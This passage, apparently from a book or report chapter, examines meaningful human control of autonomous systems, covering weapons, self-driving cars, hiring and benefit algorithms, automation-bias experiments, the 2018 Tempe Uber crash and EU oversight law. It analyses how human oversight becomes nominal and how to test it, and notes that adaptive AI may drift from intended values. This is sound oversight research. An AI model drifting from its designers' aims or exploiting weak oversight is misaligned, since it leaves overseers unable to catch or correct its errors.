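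In a third version, the company has corrected this fault and the car slows down for children everywhere, but its sensors work badly in heavy rain. The engineers know this but regard bad weather as the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes from the advertisements that the car can cope with any weather. The car responds to the right reasons on nearly every journey, so it may well track them sufficiently. Tracing fails because no one both understands the weakness and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

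These faults need different remedies. The company could retrain the faulty recognition system, or keep the car to roads that pedestrians cannot enter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept either remedy, since a system does not have to respond to situations it will never meet. Better sensors would help with the failure of tracing only incidentally. To fix that failure, the company would have to train drivers, advertise honestly and establish who decides whether the car may run in the rain.

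### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. If the company removes the steering wheel and runs the car as a shuttle in a separate lane, only in dry weather, the car can still respond to the relevant reasons. Its behaviour also still traces back to a director who understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a person can control a system from far away and long before it acts.

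Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro want a human to decide shortly before each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued instead that an army keeps enough control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons before it launches anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon would behave in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time, and a procedure that requires these judgments may not give the commander the knowledge to make them.

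Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. People can limit in advance where such a weapon operates, for how long and against what. If it does what they intended within those limits, Wood calls it an extension of their will. Wood acknowledges that this argument assumes armed forces are trying to obey the law.

Adding a person does not necessarily add control. Suppose the shuttle carries an attendant who cannot see the road but must press "continue" within half a second each time a green light appears. This is nominal oversight, because the attendant takes part in every decision without controlling any of them. A law that merely requires a human reviewer may produce the same result. Even an attendant with a good view and plenty of time might lack the training to recognise a fault, or might have a brake but no control over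 the route that makes braking necessary.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. They suggest that a self-driving car should track traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not an individual driver's private interpretation of the rules. Which reasons are relevant is a moral and political question, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it.

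Veluwenkamp finds a second ambiguity, in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose a passenger tells the car to hurry because he thinks he is late, but his watch is an hour fast. He has a motivating reason to hurry but no normative one. Engineers who have tried to apply the account usually build systems to follow people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

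Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Someone with an irresistible addiction constantly acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and a belief about how to satisfy it, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, which are normative reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's theory explains the addict's lack of control only if it concerns normative reasons, so an account of machines built on their theory must concern normative reasons too.

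Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, although those reasons are bad. But if tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, even though the commander is plainly responsible for the attack.

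Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can identify the responsible person. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that everybody has the same moral reasons. If the driver, the engineer and the regulator all have the same moral reason to prevent a fatal crash, then a car that responds to that reason is tracking the reasons of all three. Defenders of the account have three options. They can reject those moral theories, which many people accept. They can return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system behaves as it should. Veluwenkamp considers the third option the most plausible. It also handles the unlawful attack, because responsibility traces to the commander regardless of whose reasons the weapon tracks.

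Wood raises a different objection to tracking. Suppose a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when a visitor with a medical condition needs the room warm. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, yet it is still under the control of the owner, who has just forgotten the visitor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the owner is part of the system, and that owner and thermostat together were able to respond. That seems right, but tracking then requires less of the machine, since a thoughtful person nearby can compensate for the failings of almost any device that leaves enough time to intervene.

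### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses three problems that human control over weapons is supposed to solve: compliance, responsibility and dignity. They correspond to the three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give human operators in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The operator prevents unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, gives courts someone to hold to account, and ensures that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. It is not obvious that the same kind of control would solve all three problems.

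#### Compliance

The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, as Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out. It requires armed forces to use weapons lawfully, for example by distinguishing civilians from combatants. Human control would serve the law if people did this better than machines, but people also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane. According to *AI in Military*, a book chapter on accountability for war crimes in Ukraine, the ship's defence system correctly showed the plane climbing, and human error contributed to the captain's belief that it was a fighter preparing to attack.

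The argument from compliance therefore depends on evidence about whether humans or machines make more errors, and would weaken if machines became more reliable. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter forms of human control by default because nobody can yet be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. This default is sensible for now, but the reason for it will no longer apply once the uncertainty has gone.

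#### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate the machine is. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* replies that a weapon shows basic respect for dignity if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. This won't satisfy someone who cares how the decision was made, because a machine can act as a responsible combatant would without anyone having considered the victim's life.

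Tracking and tracing do not resolve this objection either, because they allow control without an operator. A weapon could meet both conditions even if nobody had considered the particular person it killed. People who object on grounds of dignity therefore need a stricter condition, such as Asaro's requirement of a human decision before each attack. They then have to say whether that condition would also forbid artillery, whose crews often fire at people they cannot see.

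#### Responsibility

Tracing addresses the responsibility gap, but it requires somebody who can understand the system's possible effects. Under ignorance, when nobody has thought of some of the effects, nobody can do this for the harms that matter most. The drunk-driving argument partly answers this problem, because people who release a system widely, knowing that they understand it poorly, can be responsible for that decision even if they could not have foreseen the particular harm. How much blame they deserve would depend on what precautions they took, such as starting small and keeping the ability to withdraw the system.

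### The charge of vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ten years of discussion have produced many definitions but little agreement. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* distinguishes people who treat it as a moral imperative to protect dignity, as an operational test of whether humans really make the decisions, or as a way of complying with existing law. Wood adds that some definitions amount to bans, since they demand live supervision of weapons designed to operate without it.

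The charge of vagueness is fair, but a legal or moral standard can be vague and still be usable. Courts have long applied the standard of reasonable care, which requires different things of a surgeon and a cyclist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their conditions depend on context. Anyone applying them has to state whose reasons count in a particular use, how reliably the system must respond to those reasons, and who has to understand the system.

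### Four properties to design for

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make tracking and tracing usable for engineers. They propose four properties and illustrate them with automated vehicles and a hiring system. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to set questions. An algorithm scores their words, facial expressions and tone of voice, and the employer interviews only those who score above a passing mark.

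1. **The system has an explicit moral domain and stays within it.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to operate. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought not to. For the hiring system, the employer might want to reduce discrimination, while applicants want some say in how they present themselves, and the designers have to settle such conflicts openly.
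2. **People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.** If a driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software assumes that the driver is, nobody is steering. In hiring, the algorithm's idea of "teamwork" has to match what the employer and applicants mean by it.
3. **People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who may overrule the algorithm but sees only a list of names has authority without ability, and it would be unfair to blame that manager for a biased shortlist.
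4. **Every action of the machine has an explicit link to a human decision.** The link runs forwards, so that the person who sets the passing mark knows at the time that it has moral consequences. It also runs backwards, so that a rejected applicant's complaint leads to the decisions that produced the rejection. This requires records of who decided what.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property may demand more than the original tracing condition, which required that someone be responsible but not that a record lead to them. Such a record addresses Veluwenkamp's worry about not knowing who is responsible. They also expect the limits of the moral domain to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and engineers cannot measure most of it. The properties came from structured discussion among researchers in several disciplines and still need testing in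 real organisations.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) arranges everyone and everything with influence over a system by their distance from its operation. The user, the machine and any remote supervisor are closest. Designers, manufacturers and trainers come next, along with the people and objects around the machine. Regulators and society are furthest away. For each, the analyst asks what they can control, what they know, and how they could correct the system.

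Corrections come in two forms. In "proximal updating", the user or the machine improves through experience, as when a driver learns where the car struggles. In "distal updating", somebody further away deliberately changes the design, the training or the rules. Calvert also adds redundancy to the theory, meaning a backup in case normal control fails, such as a remote supervisor who can stop the shuttle when its attendant faints.

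The framework is more useful for tracing than for tracking. It shows who could act on a problem, but Calvert admits that it is harder to capture whether the machine responds to human reasons, and leaves that to the designers of each system. The framework also treats a machine's own learning as a way to improve control, but learning can just as well take the machine away from what people wanted.

### Control over how a system changes

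A system may meet every condition for meaningful human control at release and fail them a year later. Van de Poel (2023) raises this concern in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*. AI systems can adapt to signals from their surroundings without human help, so their eventual behaviour depends on their history as well as their design. This makes their effects harder to foresee and leaves more of them undetermined, adding to the ignorance and indeterminacy that accompany any new technology.

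Van de Poel considers two common responses inadequate. Designing a system for values such as fairness is necessary, but the system may later adapt in ways that no longer serve those values. Giving machines moral reasoning so they can keep themselves within bounds would require an understanding of human morality that he thinks nobody has. It would also make the systems more complex, which tends to make them less predictable.

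He proposes instead to put the system's development over time under meaningful human control. This requires "meta-values", which govern how a system may change rather than what it should do in a particular case.

- Reversibility means that people can return the system to an earlier state, for example because it regularly stores versions of itself.
- Adaptability means that people can intervene and change its course while it is in use.
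- Transparency means that people can find out how and why it changed, so that they know which version to restore and how to avoid the same problem again.
- Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the way it has developed.

He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off his list of meta-values because what counts as fair or harmful varies with context and may change. People need to be able to revise those standards, and the meta-values keep that possible.

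Van de Poel asks only that the development of the AI system itself be reversible, because he considers it unrealistic to require this of all the consequences of using it. Suppose the hiring algorithm gradually learns to mark down applicants with a regional accent, and the employer notices in June and restores the version from March. This undoes the change to the algorithm, but the people it rejected in April and May have taken other jobs or are still looking for one. In Bergen's terms, going back to an earlier version helps to stop a harmful development but does little to undo its outcomes. The employer would have to reopen those applications or compensate the applicants.

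Van de Poel wants designers to build the meta-values in so firmly that the system cannot lose them as it adapts. Taken literally, this would make part of the system irreversible to keep the rest reversible, and a mistake in that part would be very hard to correct. A more sensible requirement is that the system cannot change the meta-values by itself, but people can change them through a careful procedure.

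The proposal also goes against engineers' habit of preventing unexpected uses. Van de Poel accepts that habit for a chainsaw that runs only while the user has both hands on it, because the added safety justifies the lost freedom. For AI systems, he would often leave people more room to intervene, even though some will misuse it.

### The weapons talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By 2025 the group of government experts was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states considered the older phrase too political. He regards the new phrase as developing the old one rather than rejecting it.

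In November 2026 the talks produced a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, the question that has divided them from the start.

The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are adequate and has preferred non-binding guidance to a new treaty. Its military directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not human control of each attack. Russia has also argued that existing law is sufficient, and in 2024 it voted against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on the subject.

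More than 120 states have supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and many of them want it to prohibit those that people cannot adequately control and to regulate the rest. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they are used. It also proposed that people supervise these weapons and be able to intervene. In 2023, its president and the United Nations Secretary-General urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

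The new mandate extends beyond that date. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a binding text. Even if members adopted a protocol, it would bind only the states that accept it. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the countries investing most heavily in autonomous weapons probably wouldn't take part.

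## What human control requires in practice

A law or contract can require human control without giving anybody the means to exercise it. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to detect benefit fraud, and a caseworker has to approve each suspension of payments. She sees only a name and a risk score, has a few seconds for each case and cannot open the file. When she refuses too many suspensions, her manager asks why. She soon approves them all, which still meets the requirement that a person approve each suspension.

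Like the shuttle attendant's, her oversight is only nominal, because she cannot in practice detect or prevent errors. It fails the tracking condition because her reasons make no difference to the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It recommends asking what effect the person has on the decision, and what evidence there is for that effect.

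### Seven requirements

To have real control over the suspensions, the caseworker needs seven things.

1. She needs relevant information, such as the income records behind the score and how often similar scores have been wrong. If she sees only the score, she can disagree with it only by guessing.
2. She needs time to use the information. An open file is no help to somebody who has to decide before reading it.
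3. She needs the competence to recognise a wrong result, which means knowing both the benefit rules and the algorithm's typical mistakes.
4. She needs the authority to refuse, and has to know that she has it. If a supervisor must countersign every refusal but no approvals, she has little real authority.
5. She needs to be able to refuse without being penalised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns about workplaces that measure staff by how many cases they complete, where overriding the machine can damage a career.
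6. She needs a working means of stopping the suspension. If the payment system acts overnight and her refusal arrives the next morning, the claimant still misses the rent.
7. She needs a tolerable fallback. If nobody is left who can assess claims by hand, refusing the algorithm's decision may leave the claimant with no decision at all.

Each of these seven conditions is necessary, so having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. If each were present in 90% of cases, independently of the rest, all seven would be present in only about 48% of cases (0.9⁷). In practice they tend to fail together, because an office that is short of time is often short of training too. That would raise the share of fully controlled cases above 48%, but it would also concentrate the failures in the worst-run offices.

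Competence and the fallback can also erode while the system works well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which using AI weakens the expertise people need to oversee it. It cites a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After Polish doctors had become used to AI assistance, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. A hospital that relies on its doctors as the fallback therefore has to give them regular practice without AI.

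### Experiments on automation bias

People often accept a machine's mistakes even when they have the information and authority to correct it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

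*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

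About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead trained people who are free to ignore it. It does not show whether they would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it and a good model would make serious errors in far fewer than half its cases.

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated system, but many experienced people still follow it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell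 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

How well people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the errors they could find by comparing the figure with the table, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the workers were already trying hard.

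Beck and colleagues also told some of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, and in the simple comparison it was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Offices often require a written reason for disagreeing with a system but not for agreeing. That may deter careless refusals, but it also makes approval easier.

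*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, some received advice from an AI that ignored both, and some had no AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. People followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

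EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that a fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people could override it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The paper concludes that organisations should monitor the results of decisions over time and show decision-makers data on their own biases.

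### When people override good advice

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Outside the laboratory, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a tool that scored defendants' risk, then gradually returned to their old habits, according to a study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

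Whether review improves decisions depends on both kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review increases accuracy only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, then in every 100 cases the reviewer corrects 6 and spoils 4.5, which is a small gain. If a better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 1.2 and spoils 4.9, so review makes the results worse.

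This may help to explain a result that Wilson and colleagues discuss. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and increased it where the people were better.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some often do more harm than others. If failing to catch an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the reviewer of the better machine prevents 12 units of harm and causes 4.9, so review is worthwhile again. An organisation has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can tell whether human review helps.

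Reviewers do best if they intervene selectively. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that people should simply replace their own judgement with that of a more reliable system. It has a good argument behind it, since mixing in a less reliable opinion can lower accuracy. Lange rejects it because AI systems are opaque and rarely show signs of doubt, so users may wrongly assume that the system has already considered everything they know. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

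- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

A caseworker might apply the last of these when a claimant marked as uncooperative has sent a letter showing that he was in hospital. Rules like Lange's give reviewers a reason to concentrate on cases where they can add something. Reviewers still need to know what the system considered, which is the first requirement.

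### Green's objection to oversight rules

Policymakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green also argues that because the policies are written as if people could, they make it easier for governments to adopt unreliable or unjust algorithms.

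The second flaw would make an oversight rule more harmful than having no rule. A council might refuse to let an error-prone algorithm stop people's benefits by itself, but agree once the agency promises that caseworkers will make the final decision. The supplier can then say its product only gives advice. When a claimant is wrongly cut off, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, so neither the supplier nor the senior officials who chose the algorithm have to answer for it.

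Whether a weak check is better than none depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the algorithm would wrongly suspend 1,000 people a year, and caseworkers catch 200 of these mistakes. If the city would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule protects 200 people a year. But suppose the city's old procedure wrongly suspended only 300 people a year, and the promise of human review persuaded the council to replace it. The rule has then helped to raise the number of wrongful suspensions from 300 to 800 a year.

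Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency has to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Second, the public can review the justification, and a democratic process has to approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm. Before anyone could lose benefits, the agency would have to test whether its caseworkers catch the algorithm's mistakes.

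The proposal handles the decision to adopt an algorithm better than what happens afterwards. Claimants still need somebody who can correct individual mistakes, and an algorithm that passed review may become less accurate as the population changes. Public approval also takes time and expertise that a small council may not have. These problems don't justify skipping the first stage, because an agency that can't produce evidence that its safeguard works has no basis for relying on it.

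### Testing whether oversight works

Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but they think good design can make oversight effective. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to people, prepares them for and makes part of its structure. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, not by how many people sign forms.

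Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also has to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. In the formula above, error detection needs a high *c*, and synergy also needs a low *f*.

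Human control requires overseers to receive the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. They must also be able to act, and a suitable action must be available. An organisation can test these conditions separately. If reviewers miss planted errors when the relevant record is on the screen, they may need training or a clearer display. If they notice the errors but approve the outputs anyway, the cause is more likely to be fear of a penalty or a lack of alternatives.

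The framework also divides oversight among people who see different parts of the system. In one of its examples, a hiring manager checks whether an AI's score is suitable for a particular applicant. It may not be if, for instance, poor sound has spoiled the transcript of a video interview. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of whole groups, which the manager could not see from single cases, and can switch the AI off. A compliance officer assesses complaints about fairness. But each person may assume that another will act, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they used their template to document the hiring example.

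They tried the template on four such cases, which shows that people can use it to find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it cause less harm. Better evidence that design can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and its advice on three contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

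The improvement is encouraging, but its size is uncertain, and it came partly from having other models check the first one. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and doctors may look less carefully than they would without it. An organisation that introduces such a warning should therefore also test it on errors the models are likely to share.

### The Tempe crash

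On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

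The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it, Smart Cities Dive reported. In between, the software repeatedly reclassified her as a different kind of object. The newsletter *Blind Spot* explains that it restarted its tracking of her each time, so it never detected that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. The car therefore began to slow gradually, and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time.

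The operator had some of the seven requirements but not others.

| Requirement | The operator's position |
|---|---|
| Relevant information | She could see the road, but the car gave no warning for 5.4 seconds that it was struggling to identify something ahead. |
| Time | Somebody watching the road had several seconds. Somebody relying on the alert had 0.2. |
| Competence | She knew how to drive and take over, but had to stay alert alone through long periods when nothing happened. |
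| Authority to refuse | She could take the wheel whenever she wanted. |
| Freedom from penalty | She probably had this, since taking over was her job. |
| Means of stopping | The brake pedal worked, but the car would not brake hard by itself. |
| Tolerable fallback | She could drive the car herself or park it. |

The operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time, according to Fortune (2019). The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator therefore had more real control than the caseworker with her risk scores.

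But Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the safety drivers in each test vehicle from two to one. A second person in the car might have noticed the video or the pedestrian. Fortune also reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

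Prosecutors did not bring criminal charges against Uber (Streetsblog, 2019), which settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

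Tempe fits this description in part. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who had not chosen to disable the emergency braking or remove the second driver. She was still partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning against looking no further than the operator. Blaming her may be fair, but it won't make the next test vehicle safer if the company again relies on one bored person to notice everything its software misses.

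### How much time reviewers have

Some oversight is impossible by simple arithmetic. If the benefits system produces 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, and one caseworker has to approve them all, she has:

(8 × 60 × 60) / 2,000 = 14.4 seconds for each

This allows no time for breaks or for discussing a hard case. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, more than three times as long, and still missed most of the errors that required understanding to detect.

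The city could instead require approval beforehand only for decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose these are 2% of the total, such as suspensions that would cause somebody to lose their home. There are then 40 a day, and the caseworker has:

(8 × 60) / 40 = 12 minutes for each

She could read a file in that time, and perhaps telephone the claimant. The other 1,960 decisions would take effect at once, and the city would correct mistakes afterwards. This reserves her limited time for cases where correcting a mistake later would not help, but it depends on sorting the decisions correctly.

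| Quality of the sorting | Cases for approval each day | Minutes for each | Irreversible decisions that escape approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Misses 5% of irreversible decisions | 38 | 12.6 | 2 |
| Also flags 3% of reversible decisions | About 97 | About 5 | 2 |

Two missed cases a day would add up to about 500 in a working year. The caseworker would not notice, because those cases never reach her, and she would have slightly more time for the rest. Flagging too many reversible decisions does less direct harm, but it soon uses up the time the sorting was supposed to save.

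The sorting can also go wrong because reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the person affected. The city can repay a suspended benefit a month later, but the repayment may not cover the interest for a claimant who had to borrow at a high rate in the meantime. A decision that is reversible under the rules may not be in practice, for instance if claimants don't know they can appeal. The city can check by following up a sample of successful appeals to see whether the claimants recovered what they had lost.

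Decisions that can be reversed individually can become irreversible in practice when there are too many of them. An office could correct one wrongful suspension in an afternoon, but if a fault suspended 20,000 people, the backlog might last for months. The sorting rule therefore needs to limit how many similar decisions can take effect before someone reviews them.

Whoever classifies decisions as reversible or irreversible may have an interest in the result. Managers who want quick decisions, for example, have a reason to call more of them reversible. If the algorithm classifies its own decisions, the same error can affect both the decision and its label. It would be safer for somebody outside the office to define the categories, and for staff to treat doubtful cases as irreversible until they know more.

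Decisions that need no approval still need monitoring. Suppose the caseworker spends six hours on the 40 irreversible cases, or nine minutes each, and two hours checking 24 of the others at random. If a fault affects 5% of these other decisions, the probability that her sample includes at least one faulty decision is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. But if she recognises only 31% of the faulty decisions she sees, as with the harder errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, her chance of discovering the fault that day drops to about 31%. Over five days it rises to about 85%. The city would probably discover such a fault within a week or two, which is soon enough only if it can still repair the damage by then.

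Twelve minutes per case may also be wasted if nearly every decision is correct. With an error rate of 1%, the caseworker would see a wrong decision among her 40 a day about once every two and a half days, and she might stop looking for errors. Managers can add cases with known errors and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. This keeps her in practice and lets the city measure how well its oversight works.

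### Oversight duties in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of the seven requirements into legal duties. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

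These articles cover information, competence, authority and the means of stopping reasonably well. They do not expressly guarantee enough time for each decision, or protect an employee whose manager thinks they refuse too often. A regulator could read both protections into the words "effectively" and "support", but the caseworker with 14.4 seconds would be in a stronger position if the law mentioned them.

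The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Clear standards would make the duties easier to enforce, but until the duties apply, the people these systems judge will lack their protection. Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting AI models in real time, so even clear standards may not be enough for those systems.

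Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

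The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. If a caseworker's signature means that the decision is no longer solely automated, the claimant may lose the article's protection without gaining any real review. European regulators have tried to prevent this by advising that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the machine's result.

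Enforcing either law requires a way to tell real oversight from nominal oversight. When the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine argued in an article on the Act and the Tempe crash that the law should require tests of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues caution that the legal requirements are hard to turn into criteria an inspector can measure. But an inspector could at least do as the medical researchers did and plant known errors among a system's recommendations in a safe setting, then count how many the reviewers stop.

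## Why rapid scaling works against these principles

Reversible designs, staged releases, repair services and meaningful human oversight all require a developer to spend time or money. The developer can weigh that against the harm these measures prevent, but if it has rivals, it also has to consider what they will do while it waits. In some markets, the company that grows fastest gains an advantage that slower ones never overcome.

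### What companies gain from speed and size

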